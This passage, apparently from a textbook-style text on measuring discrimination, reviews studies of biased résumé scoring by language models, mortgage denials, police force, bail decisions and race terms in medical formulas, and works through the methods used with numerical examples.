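Language models scored each résumé's suitability for the job from 0 to 100. Yu and colleagues then divided the effect of sex or race into a direct part and two indirect parts. One indirect part goes through education and experience, which they treat as a business necessity, and the other goes through name and state, which they treat as demographic proxies.

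As in the diploma example, the size of each portion can depend on which one the analyst changes first. Yu and colleagues calculate the effects in both orders and average them, so the portions always add up. In the diploma example, assuming monotonicity, this would assign half of the gap to each path. The even split would result from the averaging rule, not from anything about the employer.

They ran 120 evaluations, covering different models, occupations, résumé formats and protected attributes. In 53 of them, both qualifications and proxies had statistically significant effects. In six, direct and indirect effects in opposite directions left a total that was indistinguishable from zero. Both patterns occurred when GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored software developers:

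| Part of the effect | Men's score relative to women's |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.88 |
| Through name and state | −0.78 |
| Through education and experience | +1.63 |
| **Total** | **−0.03** |

An auditor who looked only at average scores would find no difference between men and women, but a name-swap test would probably show that the model favoured women's names. Both findings could be correct, because men's stronger qualifications on paper offset the advantage of a woman's name. These effects are small on a 100-point scale, but they could change who gets an interview if many applicants score close to the cut-off.

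The direct effect in this table is puzzling because the résumés did not state anyone's sex. The models could infer it only from details such as the name, so with those details held constant, sex should have had no direct effect. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 evaluations without photographs, and suggest that the models inferred sex or race from the résumé and used it. The effect could also come from their estimation method. They sorted first names into broad groups, such as names typical of men, so any difference between names in the same group could appear as a direct effect. If so, the division between direct effects and proxies would be unreliable, though neither part comes from the qualifications they measured.

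Adding a computer-generated photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The largest increase was for construction labourers scored by the model InternVL, where the direct advantage for men rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points. The photographs may also have varied in other ways, such as hairstyle or glasses.

Yu and colleagues have not tested whether their method recovers a known amount of discrimination planted in a model. They also count an effect as zero whenever its confidence interval includes zero, so an imprecise estimate can put an evaluation in the wrong category. The models they tested date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

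### Discrimination that the qualifications already contain

Résumé studies cover only part of the hiring process. Bertrand and Mullainathan measured callbacks, not job offers or salaries. Their study also missed jobs that people find through friends and relatives. Kline and colleagues warn that a firm that contacts both groups at equal rates may still discriminate at a later stage, or against applicants with qualifications outside the range studied.

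A more basic limitation is that an experiment with matched qualifications cannot detect discrimination in how people obtained those qualifications. The power company in Griggs required a high school diploma from both Black and white applicants. Researchers who sent it applications with matching diplomas and test scores might have found equal treatment, but they would have missed the effect of requiring a diploma in a state where far fewer Black men than white men had finished high school.

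*PopResume* includes such differences in qualifications but does not explain them. If some women have less experience because other firms refused to hire them, the effect of that discrimination is included in the 1.63 points the method attributes to business necessity. An employer would still have to prove that education and experience were necessary for the job.

The firm with the biased ratings could run an experiment by asking supervisors to rate identical samples of work under different names. If they rated the samples 4 points lower under names typical of group 1, that would be good evidence that d is about 4, provided they judge the samples as they judge their own staff. But supervisors might also have given group 1 worse assignments or less training, lowering its actual performance. The experiment would not detect this, and the firm would count the resulting difference in performance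 as legitimate.

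## Studies of lending, policing and bail records

Researchers can send employers fictitious résumés to test for discrimination, but they cannot bring a fictitious defendant before a judge or take out a mortgage with invented tax returns, so they study bail and mortgage decisions using official records. These records usually include race but leave out much of what the decision-maker knew, so separating discrimination from legitimate differences depends on what researchers can add to them.

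### Mortgage denials with and without credit scores

American mortgage lenders report their applications to the government under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. For many years the reports included an applicant's race, income, loan amount and location, but no credit score. Since 2018 most lenders have also had to report the credit score, the ratios of debt payments to income and of the loan to the property's value, and the recommendation of any automated underwriting system. These programs, run by government-backed mortgage institutions, predict default and check whether a loan meets the rules. The government still leaves credit scores out of the public files.

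Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used the confidential files for 2018 and 2019. The gap between Black and white applicants' denial rates shrinks as they compare applicants who are alike in more ways:

| What the compared applicants have in common | Gap in denial rates, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.6 |
| Income, loan amount, county and other fields available before 2018 | 8.4 |
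| The above and credit score | 5.0 |
| The above, debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios | 3.2 |
| The above and lender | 2.7 |

An analyst with only the older fields would have found an unexplained gap of 8.4 points and might have blamed lenders for all of it. This error, called omitted-variable bias, occurs when a legitimate variable that differs between groups is missing and the analyst mistakes its effect for an effect of race. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* summarises an earlier study in which in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that the study's denial estimates did not account for credit scores. In their own data, the unexplained gap for Black applicants was larger at online "fintech" lenders than elsewhere.

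The main analysis covers the nearly 9 million applications processed by one of three underwriting systems. Lenders denied 18% of the Black applicants and 8% of the white ones, a gap of 9.1 points before rounding. The gap falls to 4.3 points among applicants with the same automated recommendation, and to 2.0 after also controlling for all the other recorded variables, so together these variables account for more than three quarters of it. A well-known study of Boston lenders in the early 1990s, which also used detailed financial files, left about 8 points unexplained.

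The remaining 2 points could still be due to something the files omit, such as an applicant's cash reserves. The automated systems provide a check because they are not allowed to use race or substitutes for it such as neighbourhood. If a system turns down more Black applicants than white applicants with the same recorded finances, the gap must come from some other difference between them. Bhutta and colleagues found such a gap of 1.5 points for Black applicants, but almost none for Hispanic or Asian applicants.

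Bhutta and colleagues also measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants. If Black applicants tend to have smaller reserves, a lender that demands large reserves from everyone will reject a larger share of Black applicants. The strictest third of lenders denied Black applicants 3.8 percentage points more often than comparable white applicants, while the least strict third denied them only 0.7 points more often. Strict lenders did not attract riskier applicants, and their loans had fewer serious delinquencies. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the 2-point gap overstates the role of unequal treatment.

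The evidence from the automated systems is stronger than the evidence from strictness. A lender that rejects hardly anyone has few chances to discriminate, so even if prejudice caused the gaps, they could be larger at strict lenders. The link between strictness and the gaps was also about as strong for Asian applicants, for whom the automated systems had shown almost no hidden difference in risk. Lenders may have been checking something the systems don't use, but nobody has shown what it was.

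### When the control variables carry bias

The average credit score of Black applicants was about 40 points below that of white applicants. Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination elsewhere could explain part of this gap. For example, someone who loses a job because of race may fall behind on a debt and get a lower score. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) discusses the concern that credit scores contribute to disparities between social groups. The 2-point estimate excludes these effects by design, because it measures only whether lenders treat people with the same recorded finances differently.

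Some of the bias may come from the lenders. They often cited incomplete applications or problems verifying information for the denials that applicants' finances did not explain. In a survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to say that processing delays had forced them to redo paperwork. If lenders give Black applicants less help with their documents, an incomplete file is partly the result of discrimination. An analyst who compared only applicants with equally complete files would miss that discrimination.

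Controlling for a variable that should not count as a justification causes included-variable bias. Suppose police frisk 40% of the people they stop near certain stations and 10% of those they stop elsewhere, although people stopped in both places are equally likely to be carrying a weapon. If 80% of group 1's stops and 20% of group 0's are near those stations, police frisk 34% of group 1 and 16% of group 0. Controlling for location makes this 18-point gap disappear, even though location does not help police predict who is carrying a weapon.

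Leaving the location out would be a mistake if people near the stations really did carry weapons more often. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, propose a method called risk-adjusted regression for decisions that have a measurable purpose:

1. Use all the recorded variables to estimate the chance that the decision will serve its purpose, such as the chance that a frisk will find a weapon.
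2. Compare the groups' frisk rates, controlling only for that estimate.
3. Calculate how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

Location now matters only as far as it predicts weapons. In the example, everyone has the same estimated risk, so the full 18-point gap remains. Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City and found that the usual regressions could be misleading.

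The method needs reliable outcome data. Police learn whether someone has a weapon mostly by frisking them, so the analyst has to estimate the risk for people they did not frisk. If the recorded outcomes have label bias, the risk estimates will be biased too.

An automated underwriting recommendation resembles the estimate in step 1 because it condenses many variables into a judgement about default. It is cruder, since two people with the same recommendation can have quite different chances of defaulting. The gap falls from 4.3 points after controlling for the recommendation to 2.0 points after controlling for everything, partly because lenders apply stricter standards than the automated systems. Bhutta and colleagues found that strict lenders' loans performed better, which supports these standards, but they doubt that the standards are entirely justified when the government takes most of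 the credit risk. If the standards are not justified, controlling for the variables behind them hides a disparate impact.

### A mediation analysis of credit decisions

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) tries to divide the racial gap in mortgage denials into a direct effect of race and an indirect effect through applicants' finances. It uses public data on 89,465 applications in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants.

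The usual direct effect of race compares how lenders would treat the same people as Black and as white applicants, with their finances held at what they would have been if they were white. Rajamanickam argues that this effect cannot be identified from the data because unrecorded factors, such as inherited wealth and neighbourhood disinvestment, affect both people's finances and lenders' decisions. For example, an applicant with rich parents may have less debt and may also reassure the lender in other ways.

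The paper instead estimates randomized interventional effects, in which each person's finances are drawn at random from those of one group. It estimates a direct effect of 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.6) and an indirect effect of 6.1 points (4.1 to 8.0). It also claims that the effects are identifiable despite the hidden causes, and that 1.9 points is a lower bound on direct discrimination.

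The proof does not establish this. It equates the denial rate among people who have certain finances with the rate that would result from giving those finances to anyone in their group. The two are equal only if no hidden factor affects both finances and denial, and the paper says this condition fails.

Suppose a lender ignores race and debt, and denies exactly those applicants who have no savings. Half of each group has savings, which the data omit. Everyone without savings has high debt, as do half of the group 1 applicants with savings, but none of the group 0 applicants with savings. This example satisfies the paper's assumptions:

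| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with high debt | 50% | 75% |
| Denied, among those with high debt | 100% | 67% |
| Denied, among those with low debt | 0% | 0% |
| Denied overall | 50% | 50% |

Neither race nor debt affects anyone's application, so the true direct and indirect effects are both zero. The paper's formula gives a direct effect of (67% − 100%) × 50%, or −17 points, and an indirect effect of 67% × (75% − 50%), or +17 points.

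Another problem is that the public files do not include credit scores, so the paper infers a rough score from the interest rate if the lender made the loan and from the stated reason for denial if it did not. A variable meant to help explain the decision is therefore partly calculated from the decision. Rajamanickam expects the resulting errors to make the indirect effect look too small, but errors that depend on the decision could distort it in either direction. The direct effect of 1.9 points is close to the 2.0 points from the confidential files, but this agreement only weakly supports either figure.

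### Police records that begin with a stop

Mortgage records include the applicants whom lenders turned down, but police records usually leave out the civilians whom officers did not stop. In 2020 the political scientists Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo showed how this omission can hide discrimination in the use of force.

Suppose officers encounter 100 white civilians and 100 minority civilians who behave in the same ways. In each group, officers would stop 60 people whatever their race, perhaps on suspicion of assault, and use force against 12 of them. They would stop another 30 in each group only if those people belonged to a minority, perhaps for loitering, so they stop only the 30 minority civilians and use force against 3 of them.

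| | White | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 100 | 100 |
| Stops | 60 | 90 |
| Uses of force | 12 | 15 |
| Force per recorded stop | 20% | 16.7% |

Officers used force against three minority civilians whom they would have left alone if those civilians had been white. Yet officers seem gentler with minority civilians in the records, because they also stopped them for minor matters. Many of those stops ended without force, which lowered the rate of force per stop.

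The correction adds back the missing white encounters, none of which involved force because the officers never stopped anyone. Let ρ (rho) be the share of encounters in which officers would stop only a minority civilian, out of all those in which they would stop someone of at least one race. In the example, ρ is 30/90, or one third, and the effect of race on force is

```
minority rate − (1 − ρ) × white rate  =  16.7% − 2/3 × 20%  =  3.3 points
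```

ρ cannot be calculated from the stop records. If it can take any value from 0 to almost 1, the effect in the example could be anywhere from −3.3 to nearly 16.7 points. Knox and his colleagues narrowed ρ for New York to between 0.32 and 0.34, using earlier research on how many more minority civilians police stopped than expected and how often stops of each group uncovered something illegal. With that range, the effect in the example would be between 3.1 and 3.5 points.

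Those bounds depend on the assumptions that officers never use force without a recorded stop and that there is no situation in which they would stop a white civilian but not a minority civilian. The calculation also assumes that, in a given place and time, every encounter has the same probability of being with a minority civilian.

### Varying two assumptions together

*Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix, 2026) examines what happens if some encounters are more likely than others to be with minority civilians. Two officers on the same beat could have equally many encounters and never take race into account, with one using force in 30% of encounters and the other in 10%. If 54% of the first officer's encounters and 46% of the second's are with minority civilians, the rate of force is 20.8% for minority civilians and 19.2% for white civilians,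 a 1.6-point gap that arises entirely because minority civilians met the first officer more often.

They measure this bias with Γ, the largest factor by which the odds of meeting a minority civilian can differ between encounters in the same recorded circumstances. Γ is about 1.4 for the two officers. Analysts have to choose ρ before Γ because Γ applies to the complete set of encounters, which is undefined until someone specifies how many white encounters are missing.

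Leavitt and colleagues studied New York police stops of Black, Hispanic and white males aged 17 to 26 from 2003 to 2013. They compared stops made at similar times and in similar conditions in the same precinct, and on the same beat where the police had recorded it. Officers used force 2.3 percentage points more often against minority civilians. If officers do not discriminate in whom they stop, a Γ of only 1.06 makes the evidence of discrimination in force statistically insignificant. Setting ρ to 0.34 raises this threshold to 1.33, because including the missing white encounters makes the disparity larger. When Γ exceeds about 1.33, the result is not significant at any value of ρ.

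The new method treats the chosen ρ as a minimum, so the same number represents more discrimination in stops than it does in the 2020 formula. In a small example from the paper, there is one minority stop and one white stop, both involving force, so the recorded gap is zero. With a ρ of one half, the 2020 formula gives a gap of 1/2. The new method adds two white encounters without force, which gives a gap of 2/3. Using a ρ of 0.34 in the new method therefore favors a finding of discrimination, but the finding is still fragile.

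A Γ of 1.33 is not large. It means that if one encounter has a 50% chance of being with a minority civilian, another on the same beat could have a 57% chance. Using census data, Leavitt and colleagues found that at least 77% of encounters were in areas where neighbourhoods vary enough for this to happen. When they used the census to cap the possible bias in each area, the tipping point rose only to between 1.36 and 1.37. The census counts residents rather than people on the street, so the check is less reliable in business districts and on public transport.

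Most of the effects that remain possible beyond the tipping point are above zero, so the insignificant result does not show that the officers did not discriminate. The bias in encounters may also come from discrimination. An officer who associates minorities with crime may choose to patrol blocks where more minorities live. The analysis would attribute the resulting force to where the officer patrolled, although the officer's beliefs about race explain both the patrol choice and the force.

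### Bail judges and the defendants they detain

Bail records include both released and detained defendants, and judges have an unusually narrow legal task, which is to release most defendants before trial while limiting the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) therefore defines disparate impact as a difference in release rates between white and Black defendants who would behave in the same way if released.

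A study of 595,186 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013 found that judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. But no one can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. If detained Black defendants were riskier in ways that the records omit, comparing release rates alone would overstate the disparate impact.

The assignment of judges helps solve this problem. New York rotates its bail judges through shifts, and defendants usually appear soon after arrest, so which judge they get is close to random for a given court and time. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would show the average risk of all defendants, including those other judges detain.

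No judge released every defendant, so Arnold and colleagues had to extrapolate. For each of 268 judges, they compared the share of defendants released with the share of those released who then missed court or were rearrested. More lenient judges tended to have higher misconduct rates. Extending this pattern to a release rate of 100% gave an average misconduct risk of 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

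These two figures are enough to remove the omitted-variable bias. Of every 100 white defendants, judges released 76.7, and 20.4 of those committed misconduct. If 34.6 of the 100 would have done so when released, judges released 20.4/34.6, or 59%, of the risky defendants. The same reasoning gives approximate rates for the other groups:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, per 100 defendants | 76.7 | 69.5 |
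| Released and committed misconduct | 20.4 | 23.1 |
| Would commit misconduct if all were released | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| **Release rate of those who would not** | **86%** | **82%** |
| **Release rate of those who would** | **59%** | **53%** |

Arnold and colleagues did this calculation for each judge and adjusted for differences between courts and times, which reduced the overall gap to 6.8 points. They attributed 4.2 points, or 62%, to disparate impact and the rest to differences in risk. Two other ways of extending the pattern gave a share of 79%.

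The size of the disparate impact is uncertain, but its existence does not depend on the exact shape of the curve used for extrapolation. The misconduct rates of judges who release about 90% of defendants put the disparate impact between 4 and 7 points, with no assumptions about the people they detain. With judges who release about 80%, the range is 2 to 9 points. If white defendants' risk is 34.6%, Black defendants' risk would have to be 51.6% for the disparate impact to be zero, and that gap is almost twice as large as the estimated one.

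Controlling for criminal history and type of charge, as many studies do, lowers the estimate from 4.2 to 3.5 points. Arnold and colleagues treat this reduction as included-variable bias. A criminal record may reflect heavier policing as well as conduct, and a judge who gives it too much weight will detain more Black defendants than their risk warrants.

### What counts as discrimination in each study

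Researchers attribute 62% of the gap in bail decisions and at most 22% of the gap in mortgage decisions to discrimination, but this does not show that judges discriminate more than lenders, because the studies make different comparisons. Bhutta and colleagues compare people with the same recorded finances, whereas Arnold and colleagues compare people who would behave the same way. The second comparison is close to equalized odds. Even an accurate judge who ignored race could fail that test if the groups differed in average risk, just as the lending score based only on wealth did. The 62% includes all sources of disparate impact, and further modelling by Arnold and colleagues found evidence of both racial bias and the use of accurate generalisations about risk.

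Applying the bail definition to mortgages would probably produce a much larger estimate than 2 points. The automated systems, which ignore race, recommended against 14% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants. Some of those applicants would have repaid, and given the size of the gap, lenders probably rejected Black applicants who would have repaid at a higher rate than white applicants who would have repaid. Whether this counts as discrimination depends on whether lenders may rely on the financial variables.

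Bhutta and colleagues could not compare repayment rates by lender and race, because borrowers choose their lenders and the researchers could not match loan performance to individual applications. The police data do not show how many white civilians walked past officers without being stopped, and neither a detailed description of each stop nor the random assignment of officers would provide that number.

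Selection also happens before the mortgage and bail records begin. Lenders might discourage people from applying, so Bhutta and colleagues compared the number of credit checks with the number of applications. Black borrowers were, if anything, more likely than white borrowers to go on to apply, while Hispanic borrowers were less likely, though the credit checks covered only people who already had a mortgage. Bail records begin with an arrest, and Arnold and colleagues take earlier policing as given. If police watch Black defendants more closely after their release, the additional rearrests will make them look riskier than their conduct warrants, and the method may then understate how much of the gap is due to disparate impact.

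The firm with the biased ratings could use only part of the bail design. If it assigned employees to supervisors at random, it could learn which supervisors mark group 1 down more than others do. It still could not determine d, because all the supervisors might share part of the markdown. Arnold and colleagues could measure a bias shared by judges, because the judge who sets bail does not decide whether the defendant later appears in court.

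## Medical scores that include or omit race

Medical scores can be checked against a laboratory measurement or a later diagnosis, while mortgage and police records rarely allow such a check. Doctors still disagree about whether the formulas should include race, partly because one race term can represent several things at once. Suppose a hospital's risk formula combines a test result with a fixed adjustment for patients in group 1. Fitting the formula sets the adjustment to the average difference that remains between groups among people with the same test result. That difference could come from biology, such as how much of the tested substance people's bodies make, but also from polluted air, late treatment, or clinics recording the test less accurately for group 1. The adjustment combines these effects without showing how much each contributes. Using the averaging method means treating such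 a difference as discrimination and removing it, while including a race term in a medical formula means treating it as information about the patient and keeping it.

### The kidney multiplier

Doctors judge kidneys by how fast they filter the blood. Measuring this rate directly requires giving the patient a substance and tracking how quickly the body clears it, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when kidneys fail. An equation published in 2009 raised the estimate by 15.9% for Black patients. Its developers fitted this multiplier because Black participants in their data had more creatinine, on average, than other participants whose kidneys filtered equally fast. The conjectured reason was that Black Americans had more muscle, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025).

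For men with more than 0.9 mg of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the 2009 equation and its 2021 replacement are

```
2009:   141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age  (× 1.159 if Black)
2021:   142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age
```

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7, the 2009 equation estimates a filtration rate of 20.7 if he is Black and 17.9 if he is not. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024), American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once the rate falls below 20. Under the 2009 equation, a Black man of this age would qualify when his creatinine reached about 3.8, while a man who is not Black would qualify at about 3.4. The 2021 equation gives a rate of 19.1 for either man at a creatinine level of 3.7.

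Critics of the multiplier objected that race is a social category and that a single number ignores the diversity within it. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to address the issue. Some hospitals had already stopped applying the multiplier, which gave Black patients the estimates meant for non-Black patients. The equation's developers instead refitted it without race, using data from the same 8,254 people, 31.5% of whom were Black. After 10 months the task force told all American laboratories to adopt the new equation immediately, as *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* (2022) recounts.

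They then compared the estimates with measured filtration rates in 4,050 other people. These are the median errors, in the same units as the rates above:

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

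The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function, but removing race widened the difference between the groups' errors from 3.2 to 7.6. Refitting the equation only divided that difference between the groups. A sample with more Black participants would have made the error smaller for Black patients and larger for others, but the difference would have stayed the same. These errors are tolerable for most patients, since at least 85% of the estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured rate. The figures for Black patients are less precise because only 579 Black patients took part.

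Cystatin C, in the last row, is another substance that the kidneys filter out. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (2024) reports that race is not associated with the accuracy of equations based on it. The review also describes research in which leaving race out of creatinine equations caused systematic errors even after researchers accounted for various other influences on creatinine, so those influences don't fully explain what the multiplier represents. Doctors who use a better marker, such as cystatin C, have little need to know what it represents.

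The 2021 creatinine equation raises the estimated prevalence of chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3% among Black adults and lowers it from 11.7% to about 10% among other adults. A lower filtration estimate can lead to earlier treatment, but it can also rule out drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys.

Transplant centres also had to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) followed 274 eligible candidates at one centre. By April 2024, 109 of them had received extra waiting time, averaging 2.7 years. Another 104 received none because the centre lacked the laboratory records to show when they would have qualified. The rest had died, left the list or already received a transplant. So even with an agreed formula, the correction depended on how complete each patient's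 earlier records were.

### Lung function and the definition of healthy

Lung tests measure how much air a person can blow out, often in one second, and compare it with the amount expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Until recently, the expected amount also depended on race. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* (2022) found that the expected amount for Black Americans averaged 3.5 litres under the equation for white people and 3.0 litres under the equation for Black people. Someone who blows out 2.6 litres is at 74% of the first figure and 87% of the second. Doctors usually count 80% to 120% of the expected amount as normal.

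The kidney researchers could measure filtration directly, but nobody can measure how much air a person's lungs would have held in better conditions. The race-specific lung equations are based on people who seemed healthy, so if pollution had weakened the lungs of many Black participants without causing obvious illness, the equations would treat that damage as normal. Genes may also explain some of the difference between racial groups. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* (2025) says that both ancestry and environment affect lung function, and that race is not a substitute for ancestry. It also notes that the "race-neutral" equation now in use is a weighted average of the race-specific ones.

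Researchers estimated that switching to this average could change whether 12.5 million Americans count as having impaired breathing. One category of impairment would become 141% more common among Black people and 69% less common among white people. Disability payments to Black veterans could rise by more than $1 billion a year. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned these estimates and expects a smaller effect, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (2026) found that, in a cohort from a safety-net health system, 14.7% of Black patients' results for air exhaled in one second changed from normal to abnormal, while 10% of white patients' results changed from abnormal to normal.

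The two sets of equations predicted symptoms, hospital admissions and deaths about equally well, so overall accuracy does not show which set is right. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) found that lung function in Black patients classed as abnormal only by the race-neutral equations changed over time much as it did in Black patients classed as abnormal by both sets. This is some evidence for the new classifications, though all the patients came from one centre.

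### When a race term makes up for poor records

Doctors ask about relatives with cancer because a family history often means a higher risk. The recorded family history is less informative if patients do not know it or clinicians do not ask. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* (2022) found that two large American health systems had less family history on file for minority patients.

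Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested what this does to a prediction of colorectal cancer. They used a study of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the southeastern United States. Of these, 69% were Black, and most had joined through community health centres. Among Black participants, 5.9% reported a family history of the disease and 7.2% said they did not know, compared with 8.4% and 4.4% of white participants. Yet Black participants were slightly more likely to develop the cancer within 10 years, at 1.5% against 1.3%.

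A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 for white participants (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.38) and by 0.98 for Black participants (0.72 to 1.29), so it did not help predict cancer for Black participants. Zink and colleagues then built two algorithms that also used variables such as age, smoking and past screening. The algorithm without race applied the same family history multiplier, 1.26, to everyone. The other included race and let the effect of family history differ by race, much as the effect of qualifications can differ by group when supervisors give one group's qualifications less credit. In this algorithm, a family history multiplied the odds by 1.80 for white participants and by 1.02 for Black participants. Among people who reported no family history, it put Black participants' odds 1.38 times as high as white participants'.

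The algorithm without race predicted too little cancer for Black participants and too much for white ones, and adding race reduced both errors. It barely improved the ranking of patients, though. The chance of ranking a random Black participant who developed cancer above one who did not rose from 60.8% to 61.1%. Adding race had a larger effect on who would get attention, raising Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%.

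Underreporting alone is unlikely to explain these results. Suppose a true family history multiplies risk by 1.74 in both groups, and 12% of Black participants have one but only half of them report it. The 6% who do not report it are grouped with the 88% who have no history, which raises the average risk of people without a reported history by only about 5%. A reported history would still multiply risk by about 1.66, well above the top of the confidence interval for Black participants. False reports of a family history could weaken the association further. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting may contribute, and they attribute the 1.38 partly to unequal screening, access to care and environment. Their results hardly changed when they added education, income and insurance, or when they treated "don't know" differently. The race term improves the prediction, but only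 part of it can be a correction for missing family histories.

### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Ziad Obermeyer had earlier studied an algorithm that was biased even though its developers had left race out. Hospitals use such algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used insurance claims to predict what each patient would cost the following year, and the hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme.

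An auditor with only the scores, the costs and each patient's race would have found little wrong. Patients with the same score later had similar costs, regardless of race. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The algorithm therefore came close to satisfying predictive parity. Adding race to the model would probably have changed little, because race added little to what the score already predicted about costs.

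The medical records also showed how ill patients were. At the score that qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. Hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions, so even a perfect prediction of cost would rank Black patients too low for a programme meant for the sickest. This is label bias, and an auditor could not have found it by comparing predicted costs with actual costs.

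In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The share of Black patients in the top 3% rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure uses illnesses that a real algorithm would have to predict. They also trained three new algorithms, all without race, on different outcomes:

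| Outcome predicted | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the predicted outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but only to 26.7%, which is a more realistic estimate than 46.5% of what a hospital could achieve. The manufacturer repeated the audit on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%.

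The second outcome also has weaknesses. Records include a condition only after someone diagnoses it, so if Black patients see doctors less often, the count understates their illness and the audit understates the bias. We also can't tell from illness who caused the $1,801 gap. Obermeyer and colleagues mention transport, work, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients as possible reasons. A hospital can stop using cost to measure need without settling this.

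### When correcting a score helps to detect illness

Tests for cognitive impairment raise a related question, usually about age and education. People with little schooling tend to score lower even when they are healthy, so psychologists often correct the score:

```
corrected score = (raw score − average for unimpaired people like the patient)
                  ÷ their standard deviation
```

González-Pérez, Stensrud and Piccininni (2026), in *On the Choice of Using Raw or Demographically-Corrected Scores*, prove when correcting scores for demographics helps and when it does harm. They compare how many impaired people the raw and corrected scores detect when both wrongly flag the same share of unimpaired people. Their theorems assume that, within each group, lower scores mean impairment is more likely, and that correction gives unimpaired people in every group the same distribution of scores.

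In that case, raw scores do at least as well as corrected scores if the groups with more false alarms also have a higher chance of impairment among people whose raw score is exactly at the cut-off. Corrected scores do at least as well as raw scores if those groups have a lower chance of impairment among people at the corrected cut-off.

A causal graph helps to judge which case applies:

```
age ───→ impairment ───→ test score
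age ───────────────────→ test score
```

Correction is meant to cancel the lower arrow. But if age also causes impairment, a low average score among older people is partly a true warning, and correction discards it. Suppose unimpaired people in group 1 score 2 points lower than those in group 0, impairment takes 2 points off anyone's score, and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. A full correction adds 2 points in group 1. The most accurate correction depends on how common impairment is:

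| Odds of impairment in group 1, relative to group 0 | Most accurate correction for group 1 |
|---|---|
| Equal | Add 2 points |
| 1.6 times as high | Add 1 point |
| 2.7 times as high | None |
| 4.5 times as high | Subtract 1 point |

According to the theorems, the corrected score is better in the first row and the raw score is better in the last two. Neither theorem applies to the second row, where a partial correction is better than either score.

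González-Pérez and colleagues point out that anyone who knows which people are really impaired can check the conditions without a causal graph. The causal reading also assumes that age, impairment and the score have no other common causes. The team examined 1,317 people who had taken a common 30-point test, 28% of whom had some impairment according to a separate clinical rating. Raw scores were significantly better than age-corrected ones at cut-offs of 28 and 29, and the results were inconclusive from 25 to 27. Under a model with normally distributed scores, the raw score was better at every cut-off.

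Correction can also serve aims other than accuracy. If unimpaired people average 28 in group 0 and 26 in group 1, a cut-off of 24 wrongly flags 2% of unimpaired people in group 0 and 16% in group 1. The corrected score wrongly flags 2% in both groups. Supporters of correction consider this fairer to people with little schooling, and may accept it even if the test misses some cases as a result. But if impairment lowers scores more in one group, the corrected test will detect different shares of impaired people in the two groups, even though its false alarm rates are equal.

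### The case for and against race terms

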